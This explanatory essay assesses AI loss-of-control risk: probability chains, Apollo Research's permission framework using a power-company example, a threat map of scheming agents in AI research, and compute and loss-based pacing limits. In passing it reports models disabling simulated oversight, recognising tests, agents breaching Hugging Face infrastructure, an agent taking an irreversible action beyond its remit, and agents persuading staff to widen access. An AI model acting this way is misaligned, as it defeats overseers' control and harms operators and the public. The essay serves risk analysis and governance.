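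Cutting a premise's probability by one percentage point lowers the total more when that probability is small, because one point is a larger share of a small number. Cutting the third premise from 40% to 39% lowers the total by 0.13 percentage points, while cutting the sixth from 95% to 94% lowers it by only 0.05. But there is no reason to expect a one-point cut to be equally hard for every premise, so choosing a target also requires knowing how much effort each cut would take.

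The calculation also assumes that the other probabilities stay the same. But better training might lead companies to give their systems wider access, and a common cause such as competition could change the probabilities of several premises at once.

Separate routes give a different result. Suppose one route to loss of control has a probability of 5% and another, independent route has a probability of 2%:

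1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9%

Closing the first route leaves a total risk of 2%, and closing the second leaves 5%. Halving the first leaves about 4.5%, compared with 6% for halving the second. Here the first route is the better target if both cost the same to reduce, although closing the second could still be better value if it cost a tenth as much. Work on the first route alone cannot bring the total below 2%.

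If the two routes share a step, halving the probability of that step halves the probability of both routes and leaves about 3.5%. Engineers look for such steps by listing minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures sufficient to cause the top event. To prevent the event, people must block at least one failure in every set. In Barrett and Baum's tree, every set includes a failure of containment, but only some include a successful brain emulation. Reliable containment would therefore help against any kind of seed AI, while a ban on brain emulation would not reduce the risk from other kinds.

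The total also depends on whether the routes are independent. If the second could occur only when the first did, the total would be 5%, and closing the second route would not reduce it.

Decision-makers may be able to compare interventions even when they do not trust the overall risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for expected damage and still rank interventions in the same order. They suggest that a lower bound may be good enough for setting priorities, while a regulator deciding whether a system is safe needs a cautious upper estimate.

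### Whether long chains understate the risk

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low and partly blamed the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he argued that people who want to seem reasonable tend to give each step a probability near one half. With n steps, their answer then tends to be near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's figure lies between the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, had named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

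The trouble usually comes from failing to take the earlier steps as given. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the first, governments and companies are careless, and each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. In the second they are careful, and each step has a 10% chance. Someone who does not know which world this is should give each step, considered alone, a probability of 50%. Multiplying those figures gives 12.5%, but the right answer is much higher:

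(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 36.5%

If the first step has happened, this is probably the careless world, so the probability of the second step is 82%, and the probability of the third, once both earlier steps have happened, is 89%. The product of 50%, 82% and 89% is also 36.5%. Multiplication is therefore sound, but people who use it have to imagine learning that the earlier steps came true, and they may not adjust their estimates enough.

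Soares found signs of the problem in his own numbers. He gave the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%, although both versions describe the same catastrophe.

Soares also objected that the argument set a series of conditions only for catastrophe. Someone could equally say that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would leave a 22.5% chance of survival. He did not endorse those numbers, but he wanted forecasters to try a chain for each outcome and then reconcile the two.

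Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to go a particular way. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should get a tiny probability, and giving it one isn't a fallacy. In his view, an argument for catastrophe needs at least about three steps, because AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail at it. The chain for survival is weaker because people might survive even if not all three of its conditions hold, for example if the technical problem is easy and they solve it in less than 20 years.

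Carlsmith's argument about survival is more convincing, but Soares's point about correlation still holds. Carlsmith himself said he was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world that allows a trillion dollars of damage may also fail to stop what follows. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, but this is weak support for that estimate because he deliberately made the two versions agree.

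The chain's estimate can also be too low because the chain omits some routes to the outcome. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted that his figure was a lower bound for this reason and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Soares thought the underestimate was larger.

### Whether they overstate it

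A chain can give too high a probability if a premise contains several claims and the forecaster considers only the most plausible one. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised a problem of this kind for arguments about power-seeking, which rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power would help with many different goals. In *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he separates the claim that power is useful to an agent from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. He argues that recent mathematical results, including one by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, do not establish what the argument for catastrophe needs.

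In an invented example, a forecaster gives 65% to the premise that deployed systems will seek power, having thought mainly about whether power would be useful to them. If only three in ten systems that would benefit from power would try to get it, the figure should be about 20%, and the chain's final estimate should fall by the same proportion. A longer chain with separate steps for whether power would be useful and whether systems would seek it would have exposed the mistake. Soares worries that extra steps push estimates down artificially, but here an extra step would correct an estimate that was too high.

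One reply is that Carlsmith's premises are already about whether systems will seek power and cause damage, so a careful forecaster should have allowed for systems that could benefit from power but do not pursue it. His 40% for the third premise reflects some of that doubt. But he has since conceded that his report paid too little attention to the trade-offs an AI system would face in deciding whether to seek power, including the risk of being caught.

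Experiments offer a second reply. The models that disabled simulated oversight are evidence that some systems will act against human control in some conditions, whether or not any general theorem holds. But the experiments do not show that deployed systems will often do so, or that they would seek power on a scale that threatens everyone, both of which Carlsmith's chain needs.

When Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report, his probabilities for its six premises multiplied to about 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Soares's came to 69%. They differed greatly on the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe APS systems, to which Thorstad gave 0.1% and Soares 90%. On the fifth, about whether the damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, they gave 0.5% and 95%. They were close on whether anyone could build APS systems by 2070, at 75% and 85%, so better forecasts of when advanced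 AI will arrive would have done almost nothing to settle their disagreement.

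## Acting on deployment, affordances and permissions

A power company that wants an AI agent to maintain its software has to decide what the agent may access or change, even though Soares and Thorstad still disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) is meant for organisations in this position. It sets out how to act on deployment context, affordances and permissions while capabilities and propensities are still too poorly understood to base governance on.

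### Why the framework does not start from capabilities

Experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues compared the 2025 international report with the EU Code and found that both cover deception, autonomous replication, situational awareness and AI research. But the report also lists persuasion and theory of mind, while the Code includes items such as power-seeking, which Stix and colleagues consider a behaviour rather than a capability. Researchers also break the same capability into different parts. For example, they dispute whether autonomous replication is dangerous only if a system can copy itself.

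Even if everyone agreed on a list, they would still need to know what level of each capability is dangerous. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for AI research in their 2025 safety policies, but measured different things. A model reached Anthropic's first threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It reached Google DeepMind's if its use had already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model that speeds up senior researchers but can't replace a junior one might reach only Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control, and such thresholds do not usually account for combinations of capabilities, such as a model that is fairly good at both hacking and deception.

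When a model recognises that it is being tested, as Claude 4.6 did, its test results are a weaker basis for policy than many existing rules assume, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. But a company can check what its agent can access without relying on how the agent behaves in a test.

### The framework applied to a power company

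Suppose a power company has 400 office servers and 40 servers in its control rooms. It wants an agent to find outdated software, test the updates and install them.

The first task is to decide whether the deployment context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues consider the system's use as well as its setting, so they distinguish an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army from one that helps the same army choose targets. A context is high-stakes if a failure would probably do severe harm, and if complexity and lack of time make the failure likely to spread before people can stop it. Failures need not be more frequent there than elsewhere. Stix and colleagues put critical infrastructure, the military and AI research in this category. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

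The power company's agent would update both the billing servers and the control room's systems. A bad update to the billing servers would mean late bills, but one in the control room could leave operators unable to see which lines are live or to switch them off. The company should therefore assess the two jobs separately, even though the same model would do both.

The company also has to look for ways one failure could cause others. If the main control room and its backup run the same software, and the agent updates both on the same night, a single faulty update would disable both. The company could prevent most such failures by updating the backup a week later.

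Next, the company goes through the agent's affordances. For each one, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires it and what else the agent could do with it. The company then sets permissions by the principle of least privilege, which security engineers already apply to employees and ordinary software.

| Affordance | Does the task require it? | What else it could make possible | Permission |
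|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | No, if staff download the updates | Sending out network plans, renting computers | None |
| Test copy of the control-room software | Yes | Little, if it has no link to the live system | Change and restart it freely |
| Office servers | Yes | Stopping bills, copying customers' data | Install updates at night, with automatic restoration if a server fails |
| Control-room servers | Only to see which versions they run | Silencing alarms, deleting logs | Read version numbers, while an engineer installs the updates |
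| Messages to engineers | Yes | Talking someone into granting more access | Fill in a fixed form |

Stix and colleagues give the simpler example of an agent that manages someone's email. They would withdraw its permission to delete messages, because archiving clears an inbox just as well and the user can undo it. In a real incident in 2026, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request and could not reverse the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The agent could not have removed the other customer if its permissions had covered only its own user's entry.

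Restrictions have drawbacks, and Stix and colleagues recommend weighing the benefits of wider permissions against the loss of oversight. If the agent proposes 30 control-room updates a month and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each, the company pays for ten hours of her time. Waiting for her also reduces safety, because attackers can exploit a known flaw until she installs the update.

Government guidance is stricter. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, written by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate) with seven others, covers the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies expect companies to use language models mainly in their business networks, perhaps on data exported from the control systems. They write that such models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions.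 The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies, goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would probably keep the agent out of the control room. But when CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it observed that organisations are increasingly integrating agents into "mission-critical environments", so some may already be using agents more widely than the guidance advises.

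The framework still involves some questions about capability. The checklist by Stix and colleagues covers what an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities" and whether the system can manipulate its users. The company needs some idea of what the model can do to fill in the third column of the table. It could instead fill in the column as if a skilled human attacker had the same access. This assumption is cautious for a weak model but may not be cautious enough for a very strong one.

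### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect the framework to help now and in the near future, but doubt that people will keep the limits in place. As AI systems improve, companies and governments will gain more from giving these systems wider access, and those that hold back may fall behind competitors.

At the power company, the agent might go two years without proposing a faulty update. The engineer starts approving its proposals without reading them, so her manager lets the agent install updates directly. The company then replaces the model with a stronger one that keeps the same access. Each decision looks reasonable at the time, but the agent can end up running the control room without anyone having decided that it should.

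If this happens widely enough, society reaches what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability. In that state, an AI system has enough capability, resources and access to cause loss of control if something triggers it, or could get them without further human help. People can create this state through their own decisions, as at the power company, an AI system can create it by exploiting security flaws to widen its access, or both can happen together.

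The catalyst could then be either of two kinds of malfunction: misalignment, or what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunction, where a system fails without having any unintended goal. For example, when users asked some older GPT models about a certain rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would not prevent failures like this. To be safe in a state of vulnerability, a system would have to avoid both kinds of malfunction for its whole service life, a standard that Apollo Research says "no complex technology has yet met".

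Stix and colleagues therefore conclude that a state of vulnerability would probably lead to loss of control eventually, whether bounded or strict. They compare each deployment to "a roll of the dice", with a new roll whenever the model, its access or its use changes. While nothing has gone wrong, a situation they call suspended loss of control, people may not know whether their safeguards are working or the catalyst has not yet arrived. Stix and colleagues would prefer people to avoid the state of vulnerability, but if it arrives, they recommend prolonging the suspension with testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can affect, and emergency plans.

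The claim that disaster will "eventually" happen depends on the yearly odds staying much the same. A 1% risk every year adds up to 63% over a century. If safety work halved the risk each year, starting from 1%, the total would never reach 2%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the odds or how they will change, so their argument is a reason to keep reducing the risk but does not show that disaster is nearly certain.

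Their account of pure malfunction is also less convincing than their account of misalignment. Most software faults stop a system or make it produce nonsense, and people can then switch it off. A pure malfunction could black out a city, but to cause loss of control it would also have to be very hard to stop. Such a failure is easier to imagine if the faulty system is deeply embedded in other systems, or if it is misaligned and works to keep itself running.

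### Apollo's threat map for AI research

The power company only uses the model. The model's developer may also use AI agents to build the next model, and those agents could affect every later system. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (June 2026) sets out ways this could lead to loss of control. The central worry is that a misaligned system would pass its misalignment on to its successors, and that the developer would later lose control of more capable systems.

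The map starts from three assumptions about the AI system:

- Its developer uses it to automate some or all of the company's AI research.
- It is highly capable, though it may make mistakes and people may detect some of what it does.
- It is misaligned and prone to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend.

Leading AI companies already meet the first assumption, and their leaders have spoken of automating the work of individual researchers by 2028. The second is becoming more plausible as agents manage longer tasks. The third is disputed. Apollo Research defends it by pointing out that a scheming system would try to hide its intentions, so a developer could deploy one without knowing. This shows that the assumption could be true, but not how likely it is. The routes on the map are conditional on these assumptions, just as the later premises in Carlsmith's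 chain are conditional on the earlier ones.

The map can still help a developer decide where to put safeguards. For instance, if one route involves an agent altering its successor's training data, the developer could deny it permission to change that data without review. But the map covers only routes in which the AI system carries out the harmful actions without human involvement. That appears to leave out an agent that persuades an employee to change the data, even though manipulation is one of the main long-term worries in the *Playbook*.

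### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want to concentrate on how people deploy AI, but they are much less worried about catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Loss of control would happen only if greater capability first gave AI systems great power and those systems then acted against human interests.

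Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining great power. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that very capable systems will inevitably gain such power, so they work on alignment instead. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this because humans owe their own power mostly to technology. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but can do vastly more with better tools. Since AI is one of those tools, they doubt it will become much more capable than people who are using it.

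They made this testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. By the summer of 2026, AI systems roughly matched professional forecasters. The forecasting prediction has not failed, but AI would not have to improve much more to disprove it.

Their other reason for optimism is that organisations tend to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owner would withdraw it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

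Narayanan and Kapoor recommend least privilege among many other controls, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and designs that make actions reversible. They are sceptical about having a person approve every action, because either the reviewer tends to become a rubber stamp, much as the power company's engineer did, or the company loses business to a less careful one. They would probably trust the automatic restoration on the office servers more than the engineer's approval.

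Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Stix and colleagues about what commercial pressure will do. They expect it mostly to favour control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They concede that social media went differently, partly because harms were so hard to trace to a particular product. The power company could face both kinds of harm. Investigators could trace a blackout to a bad update, much as they trace a car crash to a fault, but a gradual loss of skills among the company's engineers would be far harder to notice or blame on anyone.

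Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis. Stix and colleagues consider military AI high-stakes. Secrecy and rivalry between countries may also weaken the incentive to be cautious with it.

### Whether the limits would hold

An agent could get round a limit by persuading someone to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence for dangerous persuasion is weak, because experiments usually ask people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. Even if they are right, the power company could still be at risk, because an agent there would not have to persuade the engineer to act against her own interests. Wider permissions would save her ten hours a month, so she might grant them after one polite and truthful request.

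It would be better for the company to let a manager who never deals with the agent decide what access it gets, and to require a second person to agree. Stix and colleagues suggest considering whether an agent should be able to ask for more access at all. In their email example, they judge the risk of manipulation to be low if it can't. The fixed form in the table is also meant to reduce this risk. Even with these measures, the manager could still widen access without being asked, because the agent had done well.

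The objection that useful agents need broad access is harder to answer. The power company can keep its agent off the internet and still get most of the benefit, but an AI developer that wants agents to automate its research has to let them write code, run experiments and help train new models. Least privilege removes access that a task doesn't require, so it offers less protection when the task itself is dangerous.

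The usual answer is to widen access gradually. The Australian Signals Directorate advises increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence in it grows, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do this anyway. But a good record can justify less confidence than it seems to. After 500 updates without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. With 360 control-room updates a year, that would be about two failures a year. The calculation also assumes that future updates will be like past ones, which would be false if the agent behaved well only until it had enough access to do something else.

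Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. These advantages are real but depend on unfinished research. An organisation that relies on them needs to know a good deal about the model's propensities, a requirement that Stix and colleagues had hoped largely to avoid.

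A sufficiently capable system might also break these limits. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may get around their framework in ways nobody can foresee. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had found an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure. Exercises in 2025 had already suggested that AI companies' monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

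Access limits can still be useful when an agent is able to break them. An agent that has to break into a server leaves more traces than one that has the password, and gives people more time to notice. This helps only if someone is watching and can cut the agent off, so access limits depend more on oversight as models get stronger.

The power company also can't set permissions for other people's agents. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They write that organisations may be slow to adopt AI, but an attacker doesn't have to go through that process. They count power grids among the systems that are badly defended and "at real risk". To make such systems resilient, meaning able to withstand harm and recover from it, they recommend paying security experts to find flaws and using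 AI to attack the systems in tests before anyone attacks them for real.

For the power company, resilience also means being able to operate without AI. The guidance on physical equipment warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment manually, and recommends training to maintain them. If the engineers can still operate the network by hand, the company can disconnect its computers during an attack and keep supplying power, whether the agent responsible is its own or someone else's.

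## Limiting capability itself

The power company's limits on its agent also have to work against the next model it installs and against other people's agents. A sufficiently capable agent might get past all of them, so some researchers want governments to limit how capable AI systems become.

### The argument that capability decides the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for limiting AI capability in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who like Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted a treaty based on similar reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature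 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Their argument about propensity starts with how developers make a model. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights or more, and nobody can read from them why the model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Tests are also weak evidence, since a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The argument requires only that nobody can tell which models have bad propensities, even if most don't.

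Limits on opportunity also weaken as capability grows, as they did when the office firm upgraded its agent. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous propensity, and access limits stop 99% of such models today. The chance that a given model is dangerous and gets past its limits is then 0.1%. If a much stronger model could get past the same limits 90% of the time, that chance would rise ninetyfold to 9%, even though neither the models' propensities nor the limits had changed.

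People usually make technology safer by learning from failures. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure, so this method would not work for those problems.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument about a real incident, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. The attack did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

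*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the risk of loss of control in each.

| Scenario | What governments do | Risk of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, then use them | Low |
| US National Project | The US races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere | High |
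| Light-Touch | Leave development mostly to companies | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Slow each other's projects by threatening to sabotage them | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements and follow from the belief that loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who doubts this would rate the second and third scenarios lower.

The main question is whether people will learn to verify propensities before anyone builds a system that can defeat outside limits. If they do, they won't need to cap capability. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making them that small would probably take many years of slower development. The argument also doesn't settle what level of capability is dangerous. Scher and colleagues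 concede that nobody knows how much training would reach that level, which is why they propose a low limit.

### The pacing letter

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. One copy lists 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324.

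The letter focuses on AI systems that automate AI research, which leading companies believe they could be close to building. Capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry and governments may need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

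They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request is close to what Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher expect humanity will need to use it, but argue that even people who disagree should want it to exist.

Amodei went further in September by calling for slower progress. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

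### Limits on training compute

Most detailed proposals limit compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Capability is hard to define in a treaty, but operations can be counted, and the largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that are hard to hide.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

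To check compliance, governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, inspections and whistleblowers. They would then track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.

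Other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a level of training compute that nobody may exceed. These caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

By late 2026, the higher compute limits looked too generous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ operations would have allowed all of these models.

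The disclosure also matters for existing laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models whose developers have safety duties, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵.

### How better algorithms erode the limit

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. After two years at that rate:

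6 × 6 = 36

If training became 36 times more efficient, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that once took 3.6 × 10²⁷. Anthropic's proposal to cut the legal threshold tenfold would offset only about 15 months of progress in efficiency.

Other estimates of the yearly gain range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The lowest uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold gain for models from 2023 to 2025. This estimate includes later training stages and measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability.

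| Yearly gain in efficiency | After two years, a fixed limit admits what once took | Time until a 10²⁴ limit admits what once took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times as much compute | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 36 times | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 256 times | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

The same progress makes small, hidden groups of chips more dangerous. The draft treaty would allow anyone to keep sixteen H100s unmonitored. Running at half their peak speed, these chips perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year. After two years of sixfold annual gains, that many operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

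These sums may overstate how much a strict limit would erode. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. A country that allowed only small runs would gain less from such discoveries.

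Kaplan's disclosure also covers most Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. How bad the news is depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities still require.

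One remedy is to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes giving an international agency the power to do this. To offset two years of sixfold annual gains, the agency would have to cut a limit of 10²⁶ to about 2.8 × 10²⁴. Each cut would also extend the ban to more training runs and more chip owners.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. For example, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that a ban might cover methods of spreading training across many sites. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. Detecting banned research is likely to be much harder than counting chips, since a researcher can have a new idea without buying any equipment.

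A less drastic remedy is to limit the compute that companies use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and uses more to serve customers. The company would log every job its chips run, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat.

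The effect might be substantial but partial. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times research compute to the power 0.45. If labour stayed the same, Dean and Larsen's cut would reduce progress to 58% of its former speed:

(20 / 66)^0.45 ≈ 0.58

A sixfold yearly gain would then fall to roughly threefold, so a fixed training limit would allow about 8 times as much after two years instead of 36 times.

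### Pauses triggered by capability

Developers could instead measure capability more directly and agree to stop when it reaches a certain level. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki proposed a version of this based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by inventing a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

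A limit of this kind could apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times faster than in the previous few years. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the trend continues, OpenAI will enter that range within about three months.

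Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The table below gives the loss of four older OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests, as 机器之心 reported them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
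| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. It might also push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because one badly designed reward can make a model misaligned.

Companies could also raise a model's loss without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. Auditors would probably notice this, but they would need to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks, and might have to train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues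 still support the proposal as a start.

Kaplan would combine loss with tests of the finished model's general capabilities, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and measures of the amount of AI research that AI systems do. Independent evaluators working inside each company would check the results. They would need access to unreleased models, since these may be the ones that speed up research.

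A waiting period is simpler because it does not require anyone to agree on which level of capability is dangerous. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it applied throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop.

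### International agreement

A company can limit its own models, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. But this gives the world only the time competitors take to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries might last a couple of years.

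Their draft treaty therefore aims to include every country, led at first by the United States and China. Both would verify compliance independently because neither would trust the other's word. Countries that stayed out could face sanctions and lose access to AI chips, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

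In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is far less demanding than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. China has also called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

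Lifland argues that a unilateral US pause would show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. A short pause would give up little of the American lead, but it would work only if China treated it as an invitation to negotiate rather than a chance to catch up.

### What limits would cost

Slower progress would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would mean giving up some benefits, but think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the treaty.

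Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose a ten-year delay cut the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points. Among 8 billion people, that would save 400 million lives on average, so the delay would be worse only if AI would otherwise have prevented more than 40 million of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. But if the delay cut the risk by only half a percentage point, the break-even figure would be 4 million deaths a year, which faster medical progress might plausibly prevent. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour the delay, and any benefits of AI besides longer lives, which would count against it.

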